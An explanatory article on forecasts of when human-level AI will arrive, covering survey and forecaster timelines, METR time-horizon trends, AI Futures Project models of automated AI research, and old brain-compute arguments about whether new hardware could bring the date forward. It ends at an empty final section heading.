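# How long human-level AI will take, and whether new computing hardware could bring it sooner

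## What does it mean to ask how long human-level AI will take?

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, about as well and about as cheaply. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Published forecasts of when it will arrive differ by decades. According to one old argument, a new kind of computing hardware could bring the date forward by making AI cheaper to train and quicker to experiment with.

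### What counts as human-level

AI reaches human ability at different times on different tasks. A system can be far better than most people at mathematics and still be unable to wire a house. Forecasting a date therefore requires first defining which tasks count, which humans set the standard, and how much the system may cost to run.

Surveys of AI researchers have used a very demanding standard. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Their milestone, "high-level machine intelligence", is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to judge whether this was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first survey in the series, deliberately tightened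 an older definition that only required a machine to carry out most human professions as well as a typical person.

Other forecasters leave physical work out. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a standing panel of experts and practised forecasters considered a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. This cost limit matters for the hardware question because cheaper computing could bring a system within the definition without making it more able. For example, an AI that did a lawyer's work at twenty times a lawyer's cost would qualify only once computing became four times cheaper.

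A third kind of milestone covers AI research alone. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a "Superhuman AI Researcher" (SAR), roughly an AI that a company would choose over the best human research team in the world if it could have only one of them. Because an SAR might be of little use to a hospital or a court, the report gives separate odds for AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects that whoever has an SAR will use it to build the more general system soon afterwards.

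The wording of a question can change a forecast by decades. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* and others when they would be able to do every *occupation*. The date for occupations was about 70 years later, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Respondents asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made them more cautious. Some may also have pictured machines actually replacing workers, despite the instruction not to.

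A definition can also be too strict in some ways and too lenient in others. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticizes a popular question on a public forecasting site for this. The question requires general robotic abilities, so an AI that could do any remote job might still not qualify. But it doesn't require the ability to carry out long projects or have new scientific insights, which many people would think essential.

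Forecasts can also differ in which stage of AI's development they date. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by its human authors, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish the first existence of a capability from its wide deployment and from its measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. Mowshowitz adds darker events that people sometimes mean when they discuss timelines, including the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. For the hardware question, the natural event to date is the first existence of the capability, since more computing would affect that most directly.

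### A forecast is a spread of probabilities

Forecasters call their expectation of when a milestone will be reached a *timeline*. People usually quote it as a single year, but a careful forecaster spreads probability over many years and assigns some to the possibility that the milestone is never reached. Here is an invented example.

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
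|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | 4% |
| 2028 | 8% | 12% |
| 2029 | 12% | 24% |
| 2030 | 10% | 34% |
| 2031 | 8% | 42% |
| 2032 | 6% | 48% |
| 2033 | 5% | 53% |
| Later, or never | 47% | |

Suppose no single later year gets more than 5%. Then the most likely year (the mode) is 2029, and the median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not, falls in 2033. The median comes after the mode because the later years, though individually unlikely, have a large combined probability. The 10% date, which matters to anyone who has to prepare for an early arrival, falls in 2028. All three dates come from the same person's forecast.

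In January 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* said that several newspapers, including the Guardian and the Independent, had compared the most likely year in the group's old forecast with the median from its new model. That made the change look bigger than it was. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, had moved his median from 2028 to the end of 2030.

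The way researchers ask for forecasts also affects the shape of the distribution they get. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve through them, and averaged the curves. Half the respondents received probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the years, while the other half received years and supplied the probabilities. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 17 years away among people who supplied years and 34 years away among people who supplied probabilities. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight. A difference of five or ten years between two surveys may therefore come from how the questions were asked rather than from any disagreement between respondents.

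Most forecasts are also conditional. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The Forecasting Research Institute collects its median year on the assumption that most of its panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Such a median leaves out futures in which AGI does not arrive, so it is earlier than a median over all futures would be.

When a forecast is a probability distribution over years, new hardware can bring the date forward by moving probability from later years to earlier ones, but only among the years after the hardware arrives. Suppose a much better computing device reaches AI companies at the start of 2032. The forecaster in the table gives a 42% chance that the milestone happens before then. In those cases the device comes too late to matter, however good it is, and the forecaster's 10% date and most likely year stay the same.

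### Hardware, software and compute

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. *Training* adjusts the parameters on data until the network performs well. *Inference* is running the finished network, for instance to answer a question or write a program. Both need hardware, the physical machines, and software, which here includes the network's design, the training method and the choice of data.

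*Compute* is the amount of calculation a job uses. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP per second measures speed, though writers often confuse it with FLOP. An *accelerator* is a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Ten thousand accelerators, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, would perform 8.64 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). A real cluster would perform fewer, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

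AI companies divide their compute between several uses, including the final training run of a new model and inference for customers. *Research compute* is the part they use for experiments, such as small training runs that test whether a new method works.

Better software lets a company get more from the same machines. Forecasters account for this with *effective compute*, which is physical compute multiplied by the improvement from better algorithms. Suppose a company trains a model with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A year later it spends twice as much, and each dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing, so the next model gets 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. By then its researchers have also found methods that reach any given level of ability with a quarter of the computation. The new model's effective compute is therefore 3 × 4 = 12 times the old one's, or 1.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP measured by last year's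 methods. That is slightly more than one *order of magnitude* (a factor of ten).

The twelvefold gain in this example is the product of a factor of 2 from spending, 1.5 from hardware and 4 from software. Only the hardware factor, the smallest of the three, is an improvement in *price-performance*, the computing speed per dollar of hardware. The numbers are invented and the real proportions have to be measured, but when someone credits "compute" with AI's progress, they may likewise be combining several factors. Effective compute is also less precise than its formula suggests, because the software factor depends on which ability is measured. A new method might save three-quarters of the calculation on one kind of task and hardly any on another.

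Most "new hardware" is the next version of today's chips, nearly all of which use silicon transistors in a technology called CMOS. Engineers can also keep the silicon but change the design, for example by doing arithmetic inside the memory or building one model's parameters permanently into the circuits. More radical proposals replace silicon transistors with a different *substrate*, the physical medium that does the computing, such as light, superconductors or living neurons. As a rule, the further a device departs from today's chips, the less of today's software it can run and the more work engineers have to redo.

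Forecasters already expect chips to improve every year, so hardware that keeps to the usual pace gives them no reason to change their predicted dates. They would have a reason if there were a *hardware leap*, a one-time gain in price-performance beyond the existing trend.

### How hardware could bring the date forward

The most familiar way new hardware could bring human-level AI sooner is by allowing a larger training run for the same money. Sarma and colleagues consider the regular relation between compute and model performance one of the more trustworthy inputs to a forecast. If a billion dollars buys 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, chips with ten times the price-performance would buy 10<sup>27</sup> for the same amount. A company could also reach 10<sup>27</sup> by spending ten billion dollars or waiting for ordinary chips to improve, so the new chips save the money or time that those alternatives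 would have taken.

Hardware can also speed up the search for better software, and cheaper chips help in a different way from faster ones. Suppose an experiment takes 30 days. If chips become three times cheaper but no faster, a research group can run three such experiments at once but still waits 30 days for the results. If chips become three times faster at the same cost per operation, the experiment takes 10 days, and the group can use what it learned to design the next one. Faster chips therefore help more when each idea builds on the one before. Either way, the benefit eventually appears in the software factor, so someone measuring AI progress could easily attribute to algorithms gains that better hardware made possible.

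The remaining route opens once AI systems do research themselves, because hardware then determines how many of them a company can afford to run and how fast each one works. If inference cost a tenth as much, the same budget would run ten times as many. They would still need computing power for their experiments, and adding more of them would help little without it. This route also requires systems that are already good at research, so it affects when AI first becomes capable of research less than it affects how quickly human-level AI in general follows.

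All of this assumes that AI lacks computing power. On a rival view, the date depends on ideas nobody has had yet. Human-level AI may need a working long-term memory, or a way to learn from video as effectively as today's models learn from text. If so, a bigger machine running the present methods would only do more of what those methods already do. Something similar happened with Lisp machines, which engineers built from the late 1970s to speed up the AI programs of the day. The programs ran faster but did not become generally intelligent.

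AI researchers do not clearly favor either side. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much less AI progress there would have been over the previous decade with only half as much of each of five inputs. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most, and halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms the least. But the averages were fairly close, and so many people answered "no difference" or "all progress lost" that Grace and colleagues suspect some misunderstood the question.

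Recent progress is evidence against the strongest version of the missing-ideas view, which held that existing methods were about to stall. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed his March 2025 forecast, which had named four drivers of progress: larger initial training runs, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), letting models compute for longer before they answer, and software that lets them carry out tasks in many steps. He found that all four had kept working. This only partly supports the view that hardware drives progress, because each of the four uses a great deal of compute but also had to be invented, and most involve more than running earlier methods on bigger computers.

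The two views are also less opposed than they look, because researchers find many of their ideas by running experiments, and experiments need compute. If an important idea is missing, researchers might find it by running more experiments, but not by doing a larger training run. If the idea comes after years of hardware improvement, there will be a *hardware overhang*, meaning more computing power already in place than the old software could use to make AI more capable. AI could then improve very quickly, even though the better hardware had done little to bring the breakthrough forward.

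## When do forecasters now expect human-level AI?

### What AI could do by late 2026

AI systems improved a great deal during 2026, and several of the best-known forecasts predate much of that improvement. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using software tools, on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. It measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, against about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had risen sixteenfold in 13 months, though the best agent still fell short on more than half the projects.

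Many forecasters rely on a different measure, the *time horizon*. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, hires skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives an AI the same tasks and fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to the time a person needs. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The curve can be written as

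P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which (t/h)<sup>β</sup> equals one quarter. If β were 1, it would be a quarter of the 50% horizon.

An AI with an eight-hour horizon may not be able to do a professional's day of work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers a computer can check, whereas most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. The people METR times also know little about the project beforehand, so they resemble new hires more than experienced staff.

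In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al.) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. By the same account, the length of task that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. The models did much worse where the work called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

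The growth rate of time horizons is better established than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The measurements are especially weak for long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January, only 31 took eight hours or longer, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set.

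Some doublings of AI's time horizon can be harder than others, even if the doubling time is steady. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AIs in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking a person two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

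### The main forecasts

The forecasts below use different definitions, and some are much older than others.

| Who | When they answered | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
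| Superforecasters on the same panel | April–May 2026 | The same | 50% by 2047, on the same condition |
| Metaculus, as reported by 80,000 Hours | February 2026 | AI meets four conditions, including general robotic ability | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
| The same researchers | October 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2116 |
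| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | A company would choose AI researchers over the best human team (SAR) | Likely in 2027 |
| The same group | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, and so can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

The panel's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. Multiplying the panel's probabilities by 80% gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065 (75% before the adjustment), which puts the 50% date at about 2057. These figures are rough because they combine medians that may come from different people. The superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting political and economic events, also gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100.

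Metaculus is a public website that combines the forecasts of anyone who takes part. In 2020, its median forecast for AGI was 50 years away. By February 2026, it was seven years away, although 80,000 Hours notes that the dates for a 25% and a 50% chance of AGI had both moved two years later over the previous year.

Surveys of AI researchers have the largest samples. AI Impacts recruited from six leading venues for its 2023 survey, up from two in 2022, when about 700 people answered. VentureBeat reported that from 2022 to 2023, the expected date for AI to do all tasks moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier. The change of sample may explain part of this shift, as may the release of ChatGPT between the two surveys.

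Some of the answers in 2023 are hard to reconcile with each other. The median respondent gave AI a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033 and 10% by 2043. Yet respondents also gave machines a 25% chance of doing *every* task, presumably including an AI researcher's, by the early 2030s. At least one answer in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers already looks decades too late. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

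### How the AI Futures Project arrives at 2027

The earliest dates in the table come from a small group of forecasters who combine a computer model with their own judgment. The AI Futures Project introduced the model's current version in *AI Futures Model* (2025). It simulates a future in which AI first takes over coding, then learns *research taste* (the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running), and finally improves itself with little human help. The coding stage ends at a milestone called the Automated Coder (AC), an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

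To predict when the AC will arrive, the forecasters have to estimate how much effective compute it needs. They originally did this with METR's time horizons, by choosing the horizon an AC must have and working out when the trend would reach it. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admit that this method has a large weakness, because nobody knows what horizon would be enough or whether any finite one would. After the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years of human work to one (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). That change alone removes about 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward by a little over six months at his estimate of four months per doubling.

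In August 2026 the group therefore added a method based on *coding uplift*, the number of times faster that AI makes a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the forecasters track uplift minus 1 and assume that it doubles at a steady rate. The date follows from three numbers:

months until AC = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>[(uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an AC, and a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus 1. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. These estimates put the AC in May 2028, counting from August 2026.

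Current uplift is uncertain. In an Anthropic survey in April 2026, employees' estimates averaged 4. A METR study measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. If the uplift for an AC is kept at 20, the same formula gives very different dates for these estimates.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated Coder arrives |
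|---|---|---|
| 4 (Anthropic employees' average) | 3.5 months | May 2027 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo's median) | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 (top of METR's measured range) | 5 months | May 2029 |

The group also built a version of the model that uses AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates for the AC. The forecasters' overall judgments differed more. In August, Kokotajlo's median for the AC was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. They gave full automation of coding a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030, January 2050 and October 2070 respectively, a range of 40 years, although they share a model and much of their evidence.

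The November update moved all of them to 2027. The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI (roughly 2<sup>0.8</sup>). Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given a speed-up that large by November 2026 a chance of under 4%. The group then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

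| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in how many of Anthropic's research tasks AI can do | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the research speed-up gained from each extra point on a general index of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
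| A simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming AI can keep improving its own software without more hardware | Sometime in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only the simulated futures with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

In the last method, the forecasters run the full model many times with different assumptions and discard every run that does not match METR's estimate. The remaining runs mostly assume that AI already has good research taste, so they reach an SAR quickly. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 over six months is slower than the growth in most of the runs they had kept.

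The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks. Several use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own reports, so an error in either would affect multiple rows. METR considered a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 plausible, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Apart from the filtered model, most of the methods leave out the extra speed that further automation would bring, so their dates may be too late.

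Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that their model did not predict this. They tried changing its parameters and structure to find out why, but reached no strong conclusion. One possible reason is that they had lowered their assumption about how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. That change was largely why the December 2025 version put full automation of coding three to five years later than their previous model. METR's estimate is evidence against the lower assumption.

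### Doubts about a date as early as 2027

Mowshowitz agrees that forecast timelines should have shortened but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks people should have changed their minds months earlier, based on what AI companies were already saying about their own progress. He points out that when growth is exponential, a small change in how fast it accelerates can dramatically change the arrival date.

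A more basic objection is that the trends describe performance on tests, and real work is harder. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. Extrapolation suggests that in September 2026 the best AI could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which would make the real horizons about 12 and 9 minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

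If Naam is right, the doubling time that matters for forecasting an SAR could be much longer than 3.6 months. But the 26.7-hour figure comes from Naam's conversion of scores on a general index of AI ability into time horizons, not from a METR measurement, and the ratios depend on that conversion. The internal data may also include tasks that no AI could complete, whatever their length, for example because necessary information was missing. This would lower the 80% horizon in particular. The comparisons also provide little evidence about Anthropic, whose progress led to the November update, because it has published less of this kind of data.

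METR's results partly support the distinction between tests and work. Companies train AI most successfully where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed METR's open-ended tasks, told reporters he was not surprised that the models fell short on them. An SAR would need to choose research directions well, so forecasters who expect one in 2027 must believe either that AI's research taste will keep improving as steadily as its coding or that AI can make up for poor choices by running more experiments.

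Forecasters who expect AGI to take decades can accept nearly all the benchmark results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has publicly argued for a multi-decade timeline. According to Epoch AI, he and Lifland disagree mainly about how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards human-level AI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel similarly wrote that models were becoming impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but becoming useful at the slower pace predicted by people with long timelines. According to Mowshowitz, Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

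### Why the dates are so far apart

Much of the gap between 2027 and 2050 exists because the forecasts are for different milestones. An SAR only has to be good at AI research, whereas the panel's AGI must cover every non-physical occupation, from tax law to film editing, and convince most of the panel. A person could expect the SAR in 2028 and the panel's agreement in 2035 without contradiction. But the definitions don't explain the whole gap, because Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI meeting most of the panel's standard will arrive before 2028.

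Timing explains some of the rest, because the panel answered in the spring, before METR's report on Anthropic and before OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem. The same people might well give earlier dates now, but it is hard to say how much earlier, because the panel has changed its views slowly. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and the superforecasters' rose by 0.4.

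The answers of researchers surveyed in 2023 depended heavily on the wording of the question. Their median date for AI that can do all tasks was 2047, 69 years earlier than their date for AI that can do all occupations. Turning such answers into a single curve adds more uncertainty, because analysts have to choose how to fit each person's answer and how to combine them (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). The 2047 median is therefore a poor reason to rule out 2030 or 2070.

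People who extrapolate trends get very different dates depending on which trend they choose. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, but data since 2024 suggest about four. Going from a working week (40 hours) to a working year (2,000 hours) takes 5.6 doublings. Starting in November 2026, horizons would reach a working year in early 2030 at seven months per doubling, or in summer 2028 at 3.6. *METR Time Horizons* argued early in 2026 that the fast pace would probably not last. It attributed that pace to AI companies rapidly increasing the compute they used for reinforcement learning, and expected it to slow once reinforcement learning took up a large part of their total compute. Horizons were still doubling at the fast pace in November.

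Forecasters also disagree about how much any bottleneck will delay progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated the delay from one bottleneck, slower growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers. If AI kept improving at its 2025 pace, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. With the slower growth, it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030, a delay of six months to a year before counting any help from AI in doing the research.

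Whether a hardware leap could matter depends largely on which of these forecasts is right. A device that reached AI companies in 2032 would arrive after the date Lifland and colleagues consider likely for an SAR, but the panel's figures place at least 80% of the probability later than 2032.

### How well earlier forecasts did

Recent forecasts of AI's abilities were mostly too cautious. Todd compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as things they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

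Todd's own mistakes show how large forecasting errors could be. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it had already scored 94% by September 2026. He also gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem like the Millennium problems by the end of 2027. But he and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

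People closer to the field have made similar mistakes. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who later joined METR, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. By early March, Cotra (2026) already thought this much too conservative, as described in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The estimate for a new model was then about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66. In the spring, experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR published a figure of 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

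Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. Epoch AI scored predictions from 421 people. Many were early in AI careers, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast was almost exactly right for FrontierMath (40%, against an actual 40.7%) and for a set of open-ended machine-learning problems. It was too high for fixing bugs in real software (88% against 80.9%) and too low for cybersecurity (62% against 82%). They also underestimated the combined annualized revenue of three leading AI companies, forecasting $16 billion against an actual $30.4 billion.

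Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same on short-term forecasts as those who expected it later. At least in this group, then, we can't use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term date to believe. That fits the disagreement between Lifland and Erdil, who could predict the same benchmark scores and still differ by decades on when human-level AI will arrive.

The AI Futures Project has also graded *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this to about 75% in July, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, but scores on a well-known coding test were 74.5% in mid-2025, against a predicted 85%.

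The speed-up that AI gives to research was also well behind the scenario in February, mainly because the forecasters had decided that their original estimate for early 2025 was too high. By November, after METR's report, they considered it five months ahead. Some of that reversal must reflect real progress during 2026, but some may come from changes in how people estimated the speed-up, which is very hard to measure. The forecast of an SAR in 2027 depends on this speed-up more than on any other number.

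## Does hardware as powerful as the brain bring human-level AI?

When AI systems were still too weak for anyone to chart their progress, forecasters tracked computer chips instead. They estimated how much computing a human brain does, worked out when a computer would match it, and expected human-level AI at about that time. This is the oldest form of the hardware argument, and most of the dates predicted this way have passed.

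### Counting the brain's operations

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the calculation in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which he first wrote in 1997. Neurons signal to each other across connections called synapses. He therefore multiplied the number of neurons by the synapses per neuron, the signals each synapse carries per second, and the information in each signal:

10<sup>11</sup> × (5 × 10<sup>3</sup>) × 10<sup>2</sup> × 5 bits = 2.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second

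Bostrom counted each bit as one operation and rounded the answer to 10<sup>17</sup>, although his dates fit the unrounded figure. He thought the true number could not be much higher, but that it might be much lower because large groups of neurons often fire together to make a signal stand out from the noise.

He took a lower figure from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998) says in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that the retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10<sup>9</sup> instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second for the whole brain.

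The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second. Bostrom assumed that this speed would keep doubling every 12 or 18 months, so the wait is

years = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>[target / (1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup>)]

| Target (operations per second) | Doublings needed | Date if speed doubles every 12 months | Date if speed doubles every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
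| 10<sup>14</sup> | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 |
| 2.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 17.3 | 2015 | 2024 |

Bostrom estimated that hardware would reach the lower target in 2004–2008 and the upper one in 2015 or 2024. He added up to ten years for AI researchers to get machines that powerful. Moravec thought nobody would tie up a $20 million computer to imitate one person, so he based his forecast on when a brain's worth of computing would cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. The inventor Ray Kurzweil also used a price of $1,000, and in 2001 he expected a computer at that price to reach 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second in 2023, according to Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*.

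Estimates of the brain's computing power were much less certain than the arithmetic. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec describes how his figure rose a hundredfold. In 1974 he compared switching in brains with switching in circuits and got 10<sup>12</sup>. In the 1980s he scaled up an estimate for the retina by number of neurons and got 10<sup>13</sup>, and in the 1990s he scaled it up by volume instead and got 10<sup>14</sup>. The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is flat and highly specialized, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute far more. Sandberg counted signals between small groups of neurons and got 10<sup>16</sup>.

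Carlsmith (2020) made a more careful estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, after consulting more than 30 experts. He assumed 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, similar to Bostrom's figure, but an average of only 0.1 to 1 firings per neuron per second, where Bostrom had assumed 100. That makes 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> signals per second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal gives a range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second is enough, and puts the chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is needed below 10%.

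In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), Carlsmith compares estimating how much computing power is enough to planning a brick bridge when you have only one existing bridge to study. You can count its bricks to learn how many are enough, but a better engineer might use far fewer.

### New devices in the old argument

Bostrom expected the silicon technology of the time to reach its physical limit in about 2007. He listed ways past it, including extreme ultraviolet light for printing finer circuits, more layers on each chip, and new materials such as gallium arsenide. In a footnote, he mentioned molecular nanotechnology (building devices molecule by molecule) and "maybe quantum computing" for the longer term. Moravec hoped for transistors that work by moving single electrons, which he thought might pack in a thousand times as much circuitry, and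 for switches made of single molecules.

The forecasters cited these devices as ways to keep the trend going, and neither predicted an earlier date on the basis of a hardware leap. A modest leap would have made little difference, since a tenfold gain equals 3.3 doublings, or three to five years on Bostrom's assumptions. Extreme ultraviolet light and stacked layers have since become ordinary parts of chipmaking, while silicon has remained the main material.

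In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom suggested that nanotechnology might also let scientists map a particular brain in enough detail to copy it into a computer. The copy would include the brain's software, so nobody would have to understand how intelligence works. Having hardware as powerful as the brain would then matter much more, but this approach depends on a scanning technology that did not exist.

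In an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Moravec described trying in 1992 to run a robot program on a Connection Machine, a computer with 4,096 small processors. Because the processors were slow to communicate, he never got more than about 40 million instructions per second. His ordinary desktop workstation managed 20 million, so two workstations would have done as well for much less money.

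### What happened when computers got there

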